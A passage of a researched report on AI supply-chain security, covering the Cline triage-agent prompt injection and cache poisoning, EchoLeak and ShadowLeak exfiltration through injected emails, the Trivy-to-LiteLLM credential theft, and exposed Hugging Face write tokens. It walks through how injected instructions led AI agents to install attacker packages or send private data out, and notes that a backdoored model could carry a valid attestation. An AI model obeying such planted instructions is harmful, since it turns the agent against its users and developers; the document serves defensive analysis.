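| Pinned version | Weak, because the copy can use the same version number | Weak, because no genuine version exists | Strong, if the pin is a commit |
| Content hash | Strong, if it comes from the genuine file | Weak, because the first file is already the attacker's | Strong, if it comes from the original model |
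| Signature | Strong, if the installer expects the owner's key | Weak, because there is no rightful signer | Strong, if the installer expects the original publisher's key |
| Reserved name | Strong | Covers only names that someone has predicted | Strong, if the site never releases old names |

A *pinned version* is a request for one exact release instead of the latest. It prevents an unexpected update, but an attacker can use the same version number on a different server. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a model to a commit, an identifier computed from one exact state of the publisher's files. A stranger who takes over the model's name can't attach that identifier to different files, so the download fails. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, such as the one Microsoft's red team found in a copy of FFmpeg.

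A *content hash* is a short string computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, so an installer that has the correct hash can reject a substitute from any source. Package managers can store versions and hashes together in a *lockfile*, which also covers indirect dependencies. Recording the hash of the genuine torchtriton would have protected PyTorch's users, but people who install nightly builds want a new file every day. A hash also can't cover code downloaded later. Koi says PhantomRaven's malicious code came from the attacker's server at every install, with no locked version.

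A lockfile also doesn't record which parts belong together. For example, a document search works only with the model that built its index. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that if an engineer updates the model but not the index, the product keeps running without any error but returns worse results.

A *signature* connects a file to a publisher. The publisher creates it with a private key, and the installer checks it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the key's holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. A slopsquatter can sign malware with their own key, so the installer also needs a record of which key belongs to each name. An attacker who has stolen a publisher's credentials may still be able to produce a signature that passes this check.

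Some signed records, called attestations, also describe how a file was made. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes check the record by building the program again and comparing hashes. This check doesn't work for a trained model, because training the same model twice gives different weights. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, an attacker who controlled the training machines could therefore issue a backdoored model with a valid attestation. They suggest using hashes to check repeatable steps, such as preparing the data, and relying on attestation only for the training itself.

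A *reserved name* is one that strangers can't register. PyTorch reserved a name with its dummy package, and registries do the same on a larger scale. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm leaves a placeholder where it has removed malware. These reservations matter because Churilov's models still suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, 13 of which npm was holding with placeholders. But nobody can reserve every name a model might invent. PyPI told Churilov that its rules still allowed people to register 41 of the names he had disclosed.

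On npm, an organisation can also own a prefix that nobody else can publish under. Four of the 104 names that all five models invented begin with a prefix belonging to the Ember project, so an attacker can't use them. Publisher names on Hugging Face work the same way, but they gave no protection in Unit 42's tests because the site let other people register them after their owners left.

Customers who use a model through a provider's service have fewer options, because they never receive a file to hash. Some providers offer names that include a release date, but the customer has to trust that the model behind the name stays the same. In his own study, Churilov requested DeepSeek's model by a general name that was supposed to mean version 3.2, but data returned with responses during the same period identified a version 4 model, so he can't be certain which one he measured.

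## The Cline triage flaw and the unauthorised release that followed

Owning a package name does not stop someone who has stolen the owner's publishing credential from releasing software under that name. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, on npm. The thief probably got the credential through an AI agent that sorted bug reports, but the evidence for this is circumstantial.

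### From a new agent to a withdrawn release

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, usually a bug report or feature request. On 21 December 2025, they added an automated job that had Anthropic's model Claude investigate each new issue and post a first reply. The job let Claude run commands on a temporary machine.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed within days that a stranger could take over this job by writing instructions in an issue. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) recounts that he reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials.

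The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline's accounts on npm and on OpenVSX, a site that distributes extensions for code editors. Khan passed this on to Cline, which assured him on 11 February that it had revoked every old credential, but one still worked. According to the company's explanation in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), staff had deleted the wrong npm token, then checked their work on a management page that didn't list the exposed one.

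At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the AI agent that the Agent-BOM researchers had used as their test case. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later. The release still remained available for about eight hours. According to Cline's advisory, listed in the public OSV database of software flaws as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*, the developers published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30.

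Cline's editor extension, which has about five million installs, was not affected. The company had correctly replaced the extension's credentials, and an audit of past releases found no unauthorised version.

### How an issue could lead to a release

The triage job put each issue's title, written by a stranger, among the developers' instructions to the model. In Khan's tests, Claude treated instructions in the title as part of its task and installed a package he had chosen. The package's code ran during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect it first.

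This gave an attacker control of one temporary machine. The job running there could read the project's code and write to its issues, but it had no publishing credentials. The attacker could reach a job that did through GitHub's *cache*, a store of files that automated jobs keep so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. On GitHub, any job that runs on a project's main branch can write to the same cache, whether or not the developers meant it to.

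Cline's nightly release job took its third-party packages from this cache. An attacker in the triage job could force the genuine packages out of the cache, leave altered ones in their place, and wait for the nightly job to run them. The nightly job held credentials for publishing test versions to npm and two extension marketplaces. Those credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because the marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher and Cline used one npm package for both kinds of release.

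GitHub had unintentionally made the cache step easier a month before Cline added the agent. It used to clear out excess files once a day, but in November 2025 it began clearing them immediately, which Khan says let an attacker swap the packages within minutes. If Cline's developers had drawn a dependency map in October, it would have understated the risk by December, even if they had changed nothing.

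A reviewer who looked at each part alone would have had some reason to approve it:

| Part | Reason to approve it | What the reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Triage job | It could only read the code, and it held no publishing credentials | It could write to the shared cache |
| Shared cache | Jobs reused stored packages only if the project's list of packages hadn't changed | The check covered the list and not the stored files |
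| Nightly job | It ran on a schedule, so a stranger's issue didn't start it | It ran files that other jobs could replace |
| Nightly credentials | Cline kept them for test versions | They could publish ordinary releases too |
| Approval of ordinary releases | A maintainer had to agree to each one | Anyone with the token could publish without going through that process |

The cache was a hidden dependency. In effect, the nightly job relied on every other job that could write to the cache, although its own instructions mentioned none of them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, says that both jobs stored their packages under the same name in the cache (Willison, 2026). If so, the developers could have found the connection by searching for that name. According to Rizwan, though, a job can reach the cache even if its instructions never refer to it. In that case a search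 would have found nothing, and the developers would have needed to know how GitHub's cache works.

In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Khan admits that he once shared the common belief that a job was safe if it had read-only rights and no secrets. His earlier research on caches showed otherwise. The security company Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, adds in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that specialised checks each cover only part of the problem. A scanner for prompt injection won't detect a poisoned cache, and a guide to securing build pipelines won't cover attacks that start with an English sentence.

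### How much of the story anyone has proved

Khan tested the prompt injection only on his own copy of the project. He reports that Claude ran his code in every attempt but does not say how many he made. For the later steps, he relied on the published instructions for Cline's jobs and on a cache technique he had used successfully against other projects. This is strong evidence that the attack was possible, especially as Cline agreed with his analysis.

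Cline also confirmed that someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0. But Rizwan describes only how an attacker "could" have stolen the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* hedges its account of the theft with "reportedly".

Khan found unusual failures between 31 January and 3 February in the public logs of Cline's nightly jobs, of a kind that his own cache-poisoning program can leave behind. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, probably through the triage job, though he calls the starting point unclear.

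Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found an earlier trace in a public archive of GitHub activity. It was a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's real project on 28 January, with a title that closely resembled Khan's test instructions. The account closed the issue about five minutes later and renamed it to describe it as a user's mistake. Khan had not yet published anything, but his test copy was public, and Bargury thinks the attacker found it by watching Khan's GitHub activity. That may be right, although other researchers had already publicly described the same kind of flaw.

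Bargury says with "high confidence" that the person behind this account stole the credentials and published the release. He thinks this person was a bug hunter, because the release was harmless and the account had just tried a different attack on a test project that invited such attempts. But his published working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open whether a third person obtained the token and published the release. Bargury couldn't recover the program that the issue would have installed.

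The dates fit Bargury's explanation well. The issue appeared on 28 January, the nightly jobs began to fail three days later, and the anonymous email to Khan arrived on 10 February. They don't identify the person who used the token a week after that. By then Cline had removed the triage job and only the token still worked, so Snyk and others are probably wrong to say that an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. The thief almost certainly took the token before most people had heard of the flaw.

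### Four thousand downloads

A vendor's article, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, takes its figure from StepSecurity's report of approximately 4,000 downloads. The number of downloads can differ from the number of compromised machines, because one computer may fetch a package several times, and security scanners and mirror sites fetch packages without running them.

The count is also about what Cline would get on an ordinary day. According to a report by the security company Socket in the AI Incident Database, people and programs download Cline around 90,000 times a week. If that traffic were even, eight hours would bring:

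90,000 × 8 / 168 ≈ 4,300

So the figure probably reflects routine installations and updates, with no sign of unusual demand for the altered version. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft's security researchers, who saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. At least some of the downloads therefore installed OpenClaw, but the number of affected machines remains unknown.

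How much harm they could have suffered is also in dispute. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a lasting foothold for an attacker, because it can run a permanent background service with access to passwords and files. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News that the release neither installed nor started this service, and rated the impact as low. Plate's assessment seems right for what was published, but an attacker could just as easily have used the same token to release a program that steals passwords.

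### Why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives commands and data as one sequence of *tokens* (words and fragments of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between commands and data. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, or mark where outside text begins and ends. Both measures make an injection less likely to work, but the model still has to infer from the text which parts to obey.

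This was particularly hard for Cline's agent because a good bug report includes steps to reproduce the fault, so the agent's job included acting on text written by strangers. It would have been much less useful if it had ignored every instruction in an issue. A rule to follow only reasonable instructions would have left the model to decide which ones were reasonable.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to *SQL injection*, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types part of a command, the database may run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

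Snyk makes this comparison when it criticises Cline for inserting issue titles directly into a prompt, and it advises developers to sanitise such text first. Snyk correctly identifies the design mistake, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous because it implies that prompt injection can be fixed just as completely. People can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so no filter can list them all. Keeping the title out of the prompt wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the agent had to read the issue to sort it.

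The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past most of the filters they faced, which supports his view, though David C says only that there may never be a complete fix. The history of SQL injection also gives some hope, because the attacks became rare once safer methods were standard. But he notes that this took about a decade of breaches, and that those methods relied on a separation that language models lack.

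He prefers to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program with authority that someone without authority tricks into acting for them. The remedy is then to limit what the model can do. He takes up a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. At the furniture shop, an assistant that had just read a stranger's ticket could do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't look up another customer's address.

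Rizwan draws a similar lesson, writing that Cline had in effect let every GitHub user run commands. Still, the rule works only if the owner knows the agent's privileges. The triage job's listed permissions gave it few rights beyond those of an ordinary visitor, who can also read the code and open issues. The job could also write to the cache, but the list did not include that ability.

### EchoLeak and the three conditions for data theft

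The same confusion can disclose data even if the model can't run any code. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an outsider only had to send the employee an email. Its instructions seemed to address a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search could retrieve the email, and the model would follow its instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the data out. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would pass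 the request on to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the company had seen no evidence of real attacks.

Willison (2025) recognised a pattern he had already seen in a dozen products. An attacker can steal data when a system has access to private information, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. Copilot met all three conditions through its ordinary functions, so the attacker needed no stolen password or malicious program. Cline's triage job met the second and third, but the only secret it could reach directly was the key it used to call Claude. It could reach the publishing credentials only through the cache. Applying Willison's test to the triage job alone would have suggested a modest loss, so the test has to include every job that can later run or read what the agent leaves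 behind.

### What it would have cost to break each chain

The best single change for Cline was to stop the nightly job from loading packages from the shared cache. Khan estimates that this adds a few minutes of build time. The change would have worked even if the thief got in other than through the triage agent, as long as they used the poisoned cache to reach the credentials.

Preventing the agent from running commands or changing files would also have broken the chain that Khan described. The agent could still have read issues, labelled them and answered simple questions, but it couldn't have run code to check whether a reported fault was real. A stranger might still have persuaded it to post a misleading reply. After the disclosure, Cline removed the agent entirely and stopped using the cache in any job with publishing credentials.

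The theft had probably already happened by 9 February, and the last chance to prevent the release was to revoke the right token, which Cline could have done without any loss of function. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now uses *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts a release from an approved build job that proves its identity each time. Likhith says that Cline's earlier releases already used this method, whereas Rizwan presents the resulting records of origin as new in version 2.4.0. If Likhith is right, Cline had left the old token active as a second way to publish. Plate advises projects to disable such tokens when they adopt trusted publishing. The main drawback is that developers then can't publish an urgent fix by hand when the build system is down.

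Users could have protected themselves from version 2.3.0 by waiting before installing new releases. StepSecurity offers a check that rejects any npm package less than two days old, which would have blocked this version for the whole time it was available. The check would also delay urgent security fixes unless someone made an exception.

The smallest effective change against EchoLeak was to stop Copilot's answers from loading images from outside the company, whether directly or through another Microsoft service. Employees would have lost some pictures and previews. The change would have stopped the version of the attack that needed no click, but Ravia's team had also found one in which the employee clicks a link, so Copilot would have had to remove outside links as well.

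Reddy and Gujral propose a more thorough separation that never puts text from external senders in the same prompt as internal documents. That would have broken the chain earlier, before the model could combine the attacker's instructions with private data. It would also have made the assistant much less useful, since an employee could no longer ask it to compare a customer's email with the contract on file.

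Stopping data from leaving is harder when an agent's job is to visit websites. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The attacker hid text in an email instructing the agent to find private details in the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's web address. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so a rule in the user's browser would have had no effect, and the user's company might have seen no trace of the request. An operator could limit the agent to a list of approved sites while it has access to email, but the agent would then be unable to search most of the web.

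## How stolen credentials spread from Trivy to LiteLLM and its users

The person who stole Cline's token published one harmless release with it. A month later, a group known as TeamPCP put malware into Trivy, a security scanner, and the malware copied credentials from projects that ran the scanner. One of those projects was LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to many model providers. On 24 March 2026 the attackers published altered releases of LiteLLM that collected its users' credentials.

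### The theft from Trivy

Trivy checks software for known flaws, and developers often run it in their build pipelines. Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the attack began in late February, when someone exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs on GitHub and obtained a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used those to publish an altered version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

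The attackers also changed what older version names pointed to. Many pipelines run Trivy through a GitHub component called trivy-action and choose a version by its *tag*, a label attached to one state of the code. Anyone with enough rights over a GitHub project can move its tags, though the pipelines' developers had assumed that a tag always referred to the same version. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code, so pipelines whose settings hadn't changed in years began to run it.

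GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua suspects that the attackers moved the tags first and then locked them. It gives two possible explanations for why one tag was not altered. GitHub's protection for immutable releases may have blocked the change, or the tag may already have pointed to the code on which the attackers based their own. Only the first would be a reason to rely on that protection, and Aqua advises users to pin a commit instead.

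The altered component copied secrets and then ran the real scan, so developers saw the results they expected. It looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, tokens for publishing software, and cryptocurrency wallets. On developers' own computers, the altered Trivy program also installed software that could fetch more code later.

Aqua says its team contained the attack within about three hours, but by its own list of risky periods, trivy-action remained dangerous for nearly 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more altered versions on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software images, and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers who downloaded the affected images between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March, a period of more than three days.

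Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products. It has an interest in saying so, but its explanation is plausible. It says the commercial version comes from separate systems, and that engineers add open-source changes to it only after a delay and a security review.

The name TeamPCP comes from a comment in the malware. Anyone could have written that comment, but Aqua considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools for attacking cloud systems.

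### From the scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its own build pipeline. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes that let the compromise spread from Trivy to the LiteLLM library. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two image stores, so any step could read them, including Trivy, which only needed to read code. The pipeline also didn't pin Trivy to a known version.

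The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main code on GitHub, so a customer who reviewed the public source would have seen nothing wrong.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states as fact that the exposed token came from the Trivy attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes there is a connection, and that it hired Google's Mandiant team to examine the publishing chain. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting LiteLLM's pipeline to Trivy. The timing and the pipeline's design make the connection very likely.

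The attack came to light partly by luck, when the LiteLLM package crashed inside Cursor, a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). Callum McMahon at Futuresearch then found that GitHub had no release matching its new versions.

The altered packages looked for much the same secrets as the altered Trivy. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes researchers at Endor Labs as saying that the malware also tried to spread between machines in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and could leave behind a program to download more code. Version 1.82.8 ran its malware whenever Python started, so a company that had installed LiteLLM could lose its keys even if nobody used it.

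Many victims may never have chosen to install LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and other AI tools install it as a dependency. Customers who ran the official LiteLLM Docker image were not affected, because that image pinned its package versions.

### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the altered releases were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, about half of it before a user first reported the malware and the rest between that report and when PyPI quarantined the package. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed an unpinned version of the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. That window ends at 16:00 because LiteLLM had finished deleting the releases by then.

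PyPI's download count helps to settle the disagreement over how long the altered versions were available. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of them. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute. At that rate, there would be at most about 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every install fetched the newest version. Unless there was an unusual surge, the altered versions were available for longer than that.

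The same figures give a rough estimate of how many users had not pinned a version. Divide the downloads of the altered versions by all the installs expected in that time, using PyPI's average of 1,700 a minute over 152 minutes:

119,000 / (1,700 × 152) ≈ 0.46

PyPI puts the share at 40% to 50%. The estimate assumes that traffic that morning was close to the weekly average. Like the Cline figure, it counts downloads, not affected machines.

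### Why a scanner and a model gateway were good targets

The attack depended on three connections, each of which gave one program access to secrets that belonged to another:

| Component | Who relied on it | Secrets within its reach | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's automated jobs | Everyone who downloaded Trivy or used its tags | Credentials for releasing Trivy | The ability to publish an altered scanner |
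| Trivy | Build pipelines, including LiteLLM's | Credentials for releasing LiteLLM | The ability to publish an altered library |
| LiteLLM | AI applications and agent frameworks | Cloud keys, database passwords and model providers' keys | Access to the systems of LiteLLM's users |

Suppose the furniture shop adds a gateway such as LiteLLM so that its assistant can switch to another model when one provider fails. The gateway needs a key for every provider, and all the assistant's prompts pass through it. The shop also runs a scanner in its build pipeline, which holds the credential for publishing to the live servers. An engineer who maps the shop's system by following a customer's request will find the gateway but will probably leave out the scanner, because no customer's request passes through it.

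Kiran Raj of Endor Labs told ITPro that TeamPCP deliberately chose these tools because they run where credentials are likely to be. The group's other targets support his explanation. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the group attacked KICS, another security scanner, made by Checkmarx, after Trivy and before LiteLLM.

Keys can also end up in places their owner doesn't expect. On 18 March, six days before the altered releases, LiteLLM reported a fault in how it logged some guardrail results. The fault could leave users' API keys in readable form in the logs and in the records that the gateway sent to monitoring services. For affected users, a map of who could read their keys had to include everyone who could read the logs.

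An attacker with a single gateway account may not need to alter the LiteLLM package at all. In October, ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* described two flaws found by Check Point, a security company. One let any user of a gateway, even one with read-only access, take control of it. The other let a user redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and collect the providers' API keys. LiteLLM has fixed both flaws.

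### How many organisations lost credentials

The best-known counts appeared in August, almost five months after the attack. The security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). CloudSEK, another security company, counted close to 2,500 organisations.

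| What was counted | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the altered versions | Over 119,000 | PyPI |
| Corporate domains in the stolen data | 2,488 | Hudson Rock, reported by Help Net Security |
| Exposed organisations | Close to 2,500 | CloudSEK, reported by Help Net Security |
| Affected software pipelines | 434,000 | 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026), citing both companies |

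The two counts of about 2,500 may both come from the same stolen files, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is complete. A company's domain could appear in the archive because a contractor's laptop held a password for one of the company's systems. That would be a serious exposure, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had used the password.

The figure for pipelines is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded, so most of those pipelines can't each have fetched an altered LiteLLM from PyPI. Some may have run the altered Trivy, or one stolen credential may have exposed many pipelines at once. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) repeats the pipeline figure, but it is a machine-written entry in an incident database and adds no independent count.

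### Copied data and altered data

One branch of the attack reached Mercor, which supplies training data and expert work to AI laboratories. Someone who stole Mercor's data might learn how a laboratory trains its models, and someone with write access could change what those models learn.

Attackers who hope to sell data or collect a ransom have a reason to exaggerate what they took. Their claims need support from the company or its customers, who can compare a sample with the original files. A genuine sample proves that the attackers copied those files, but it is weak evidence of what else they took and no evidence of whether they changed anything.

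The public accounts from Aqua, LiteLLM and PyPI describe malware that copied secrets, but none reports that anyone used those secrets to alter a customer's training data. This is limited reassurance, because the three organisations investigated their own systems, not those of every company downstream. The malware could also download further code, so the attackers could later have gone beyond its initial targets.

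A data supplier could look for changes by comparing its files with hashes recorded before 24 March, or with backups that the stolen credentials couldn't reach. Logs of who wrote to the files would help too, unless the same credentials let the attackers delete them. Without such records, the supplier could say only that it had found no sign of alteration.

### From stolen tokens to package worms

Some of the tokens stolen from developers' machines and pipelines let attackers publish other packages. PyPI describes the resulting cycle, in which attackers add malware to a popular package, collect publishing tokens from the people who install it, and use those tokens to alter more packages. A *worm* is malware that carries out this cycle by itself.

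Datadog reports that a worm called CanisterWorm spread on npm soon after the Trivy attack. Aqua warned its users that attackers were already using stolen npm tokens to spread malware there. On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM releases, altered versions of Telnyx, another Python package, appeared on PyPI. They stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than the altered LiteLLM versions, although PyPI quarantined them automatically once enough trusted users had reported them.

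A simple calculation shows what keeps such an attack going. Let D be the number of downloads of an altered package, p the share that reach a machine with a token for publishing some other package, and q the share of those tokens that still work when the attacker tries them. The expected number of usable tokens is:

D × p × q

If one in 10,000 of PyPI's 119,000 downloads reaches such a token (p) and half the tokens still work (q), the attacker can expect about six working tokens. If owners revoke tokens so quickly that only 5% still work, the attacker can expect 0.6. An attack tends to die out when each compromised package leads to fewer than one new one on average. These values of p and q are guesses, and few packages have as many downloads as LiteLLM, but owners can lower q even after the theft by revoking tokens.

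The next large wave came on 11 May 2026, when the security company Aikido found an attack it named Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, the attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of which was the official Python library of Mistral AI, a French model developer.

LiteLLM was unaffected this time because it connects customers to Mistral's models by sending requests straight to Mistral's service, without installing the library. Writing and maintaining that connection takes more work, but it means LiteLLM doesn't have to trust the package or everyone who can publish it.

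### Keys that still worked months later

PyPI can stop people from installing a malicious release, but it can't cancel an AWS key the malware has already copied. Only the key's owner or AWS can do that, and the owner first has to know which keys were on the affected machine. Copies of the release may also remain in a company's own package store or in images its engineers built that day.

Aqua's two incomplete clean-ups in March, like Cline's in February, show how easy it is to miss a credential.

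Some of the keys taken in March were apparently still valid in August. 24 Канал, a Ukrainian news site relaying a TechRadar report, attributes this to independent security researcher Kevin Beaumont. It adds that affected organisations had said publicly they had replaced all their compromised keys. Beaumont's statement doesn't show how many keys still worked or whether criminals had used them.

Attackers hit LiteLLM a second time on 21 October, using a key unrelated to the March theft. According to the company's analysis, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), somebody published a configuration file on 27 May that contained the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

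On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform, where they found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The platform only needed a token that could propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every project. The attacker used this token to run jobs that extracted two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new defences, which included trusted publishing, signed images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But that week the company had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

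Two approvals are much safer than one if an attacker has to compromise two people separately. Here one token led to the others, so the approvals weren't independent.

Early reports in Help Net Security and IT-Administrator repeated LiteLLM's first theory, that the attacker found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, where the coding assistant Claude Code had in some cases exposed them. LiteLLM now says that parts of its early account were wrong or incomplete and refers readers to the later analysis.

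The altered version, 1.107.0, stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and received about 49,000 downloads. The security company Socket puts LiteLLM's usual traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 2,280 a minute. The calculation used for March now gives:

49,000 / (2,280 × 104) ≈ 0.21

The share of installs that fetched the newest version may therefore have fallen by half since March. The two estimates use different sources and times of day, so they're only weak evidence that users became more careful.

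Researchers at Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, so replacing a key the next morning would have been too late to prevent its first use. The attackers checked whether the keys gave access to AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, which suggests they planned to run models at the victims' expense. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes LiteLLM's conclusion that the attackers wanted "upstream inference API tokens", the keys that gateways use to call model providers.

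### What short-lived credentials and separate jobs change

A long-lived PyPI token works until someone revokes it. Under trusted publishing, which Cline also adopted after its attack, each token soon expires, so a thief has to use it almost at once. In March the attackers seem to have waited. Docker and Aqua removed the last altered Trivy images on the morning of 23 March, and the altered LiteLLM appeared more than 26 hours later. If LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy before the images were removed, a token that lasted only minutes would have expired before the attackers could publish the altered LiteLLM.

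After March, LiteLLM split its pipeline into four separate jobs: two kinds of tests, security scans, and publishing. A compromised scanner can still read the code and any secrets the scanning job holds, but it can't read the publishing job's credentials. Storage shared between the jobs has to be separated too, including caches like the one at Cline.

The two LiteLLM attacks show how differently the same controls can perform:

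| Control | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have expired before the attackers used them | LiteLLM used them, but the attacker controlled the job that received them |
| Separate scanning and publishing jobs | Would have kept the scanner away from the publishing credentials | Little help, because an owner's token could change the jobs |
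| Revoking every exposed credential | Would have stopped the attack if Aqua had completed it on 1 March | Would have stopped the attack at any time before 10 October |
| Waiting three days before installing a release | Would have protected LiteLLM's users | Would have protected users who installed from PyPI |

The main drawbacks of separation are extra configuration and slower builds. Revoking a single key takes little work, but a company that doesn't know where it uses the key may put off revoking it for fear of breaking something. A record of which programs use each credential helps the company revoke keys faster, and after a theft it can be as useful as a list of packages.

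PyPI, like StepSecurity, recommends waiting before installing new releases. McMahon discovered the malware when his package crashed, and one objection is that nobody would make such discoveries if everyone waited. PyPI answers that security researchers regularly scan new packages, so detection doesn't depend entirely on victims.

Users who relied on official Docker images were safe in March, but in October several common image tags pointed to the malicious version for more than two hours. LiteLLM's own pipeline had built that version from a lookalike project and signed it, so checking the signature would not have exposed it. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, so there is one less secret to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline could still use it to sign a malicious release.

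## From access to data or weights to a changed model

The people who attacked LiteLLM could change what its software did as soon as they could publish a release. Changing a model through its training data takes longer, because enough altered files have to enter a training run and their effect has to survive later training and testing. The theft from Mercor may have brought attackers close to such data, but copying files does not change a model. Someone who can replace a model's finished weights skips most of these steps.

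### Write access to published models

Developers can use a token to let a program change their models on Hugging Face. In November 2023 the company Lasso Security searched public code for tokens that developers had left there by mistake. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports finding 1,681 that still worked, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. The tokens of 655 users could write as well as read, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's projects.

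The organisations included Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience, which publish the Llama 2, Pythia and Bloom models. Lasso created an empty test model under Meta's name to show that the access was real. Anyone with the tokens could also change 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month.

Many of the owners revoked their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face had retired an older kind of token for organisations but had blocked only its write access, so Lanyado could still use one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face then closed that gap too.

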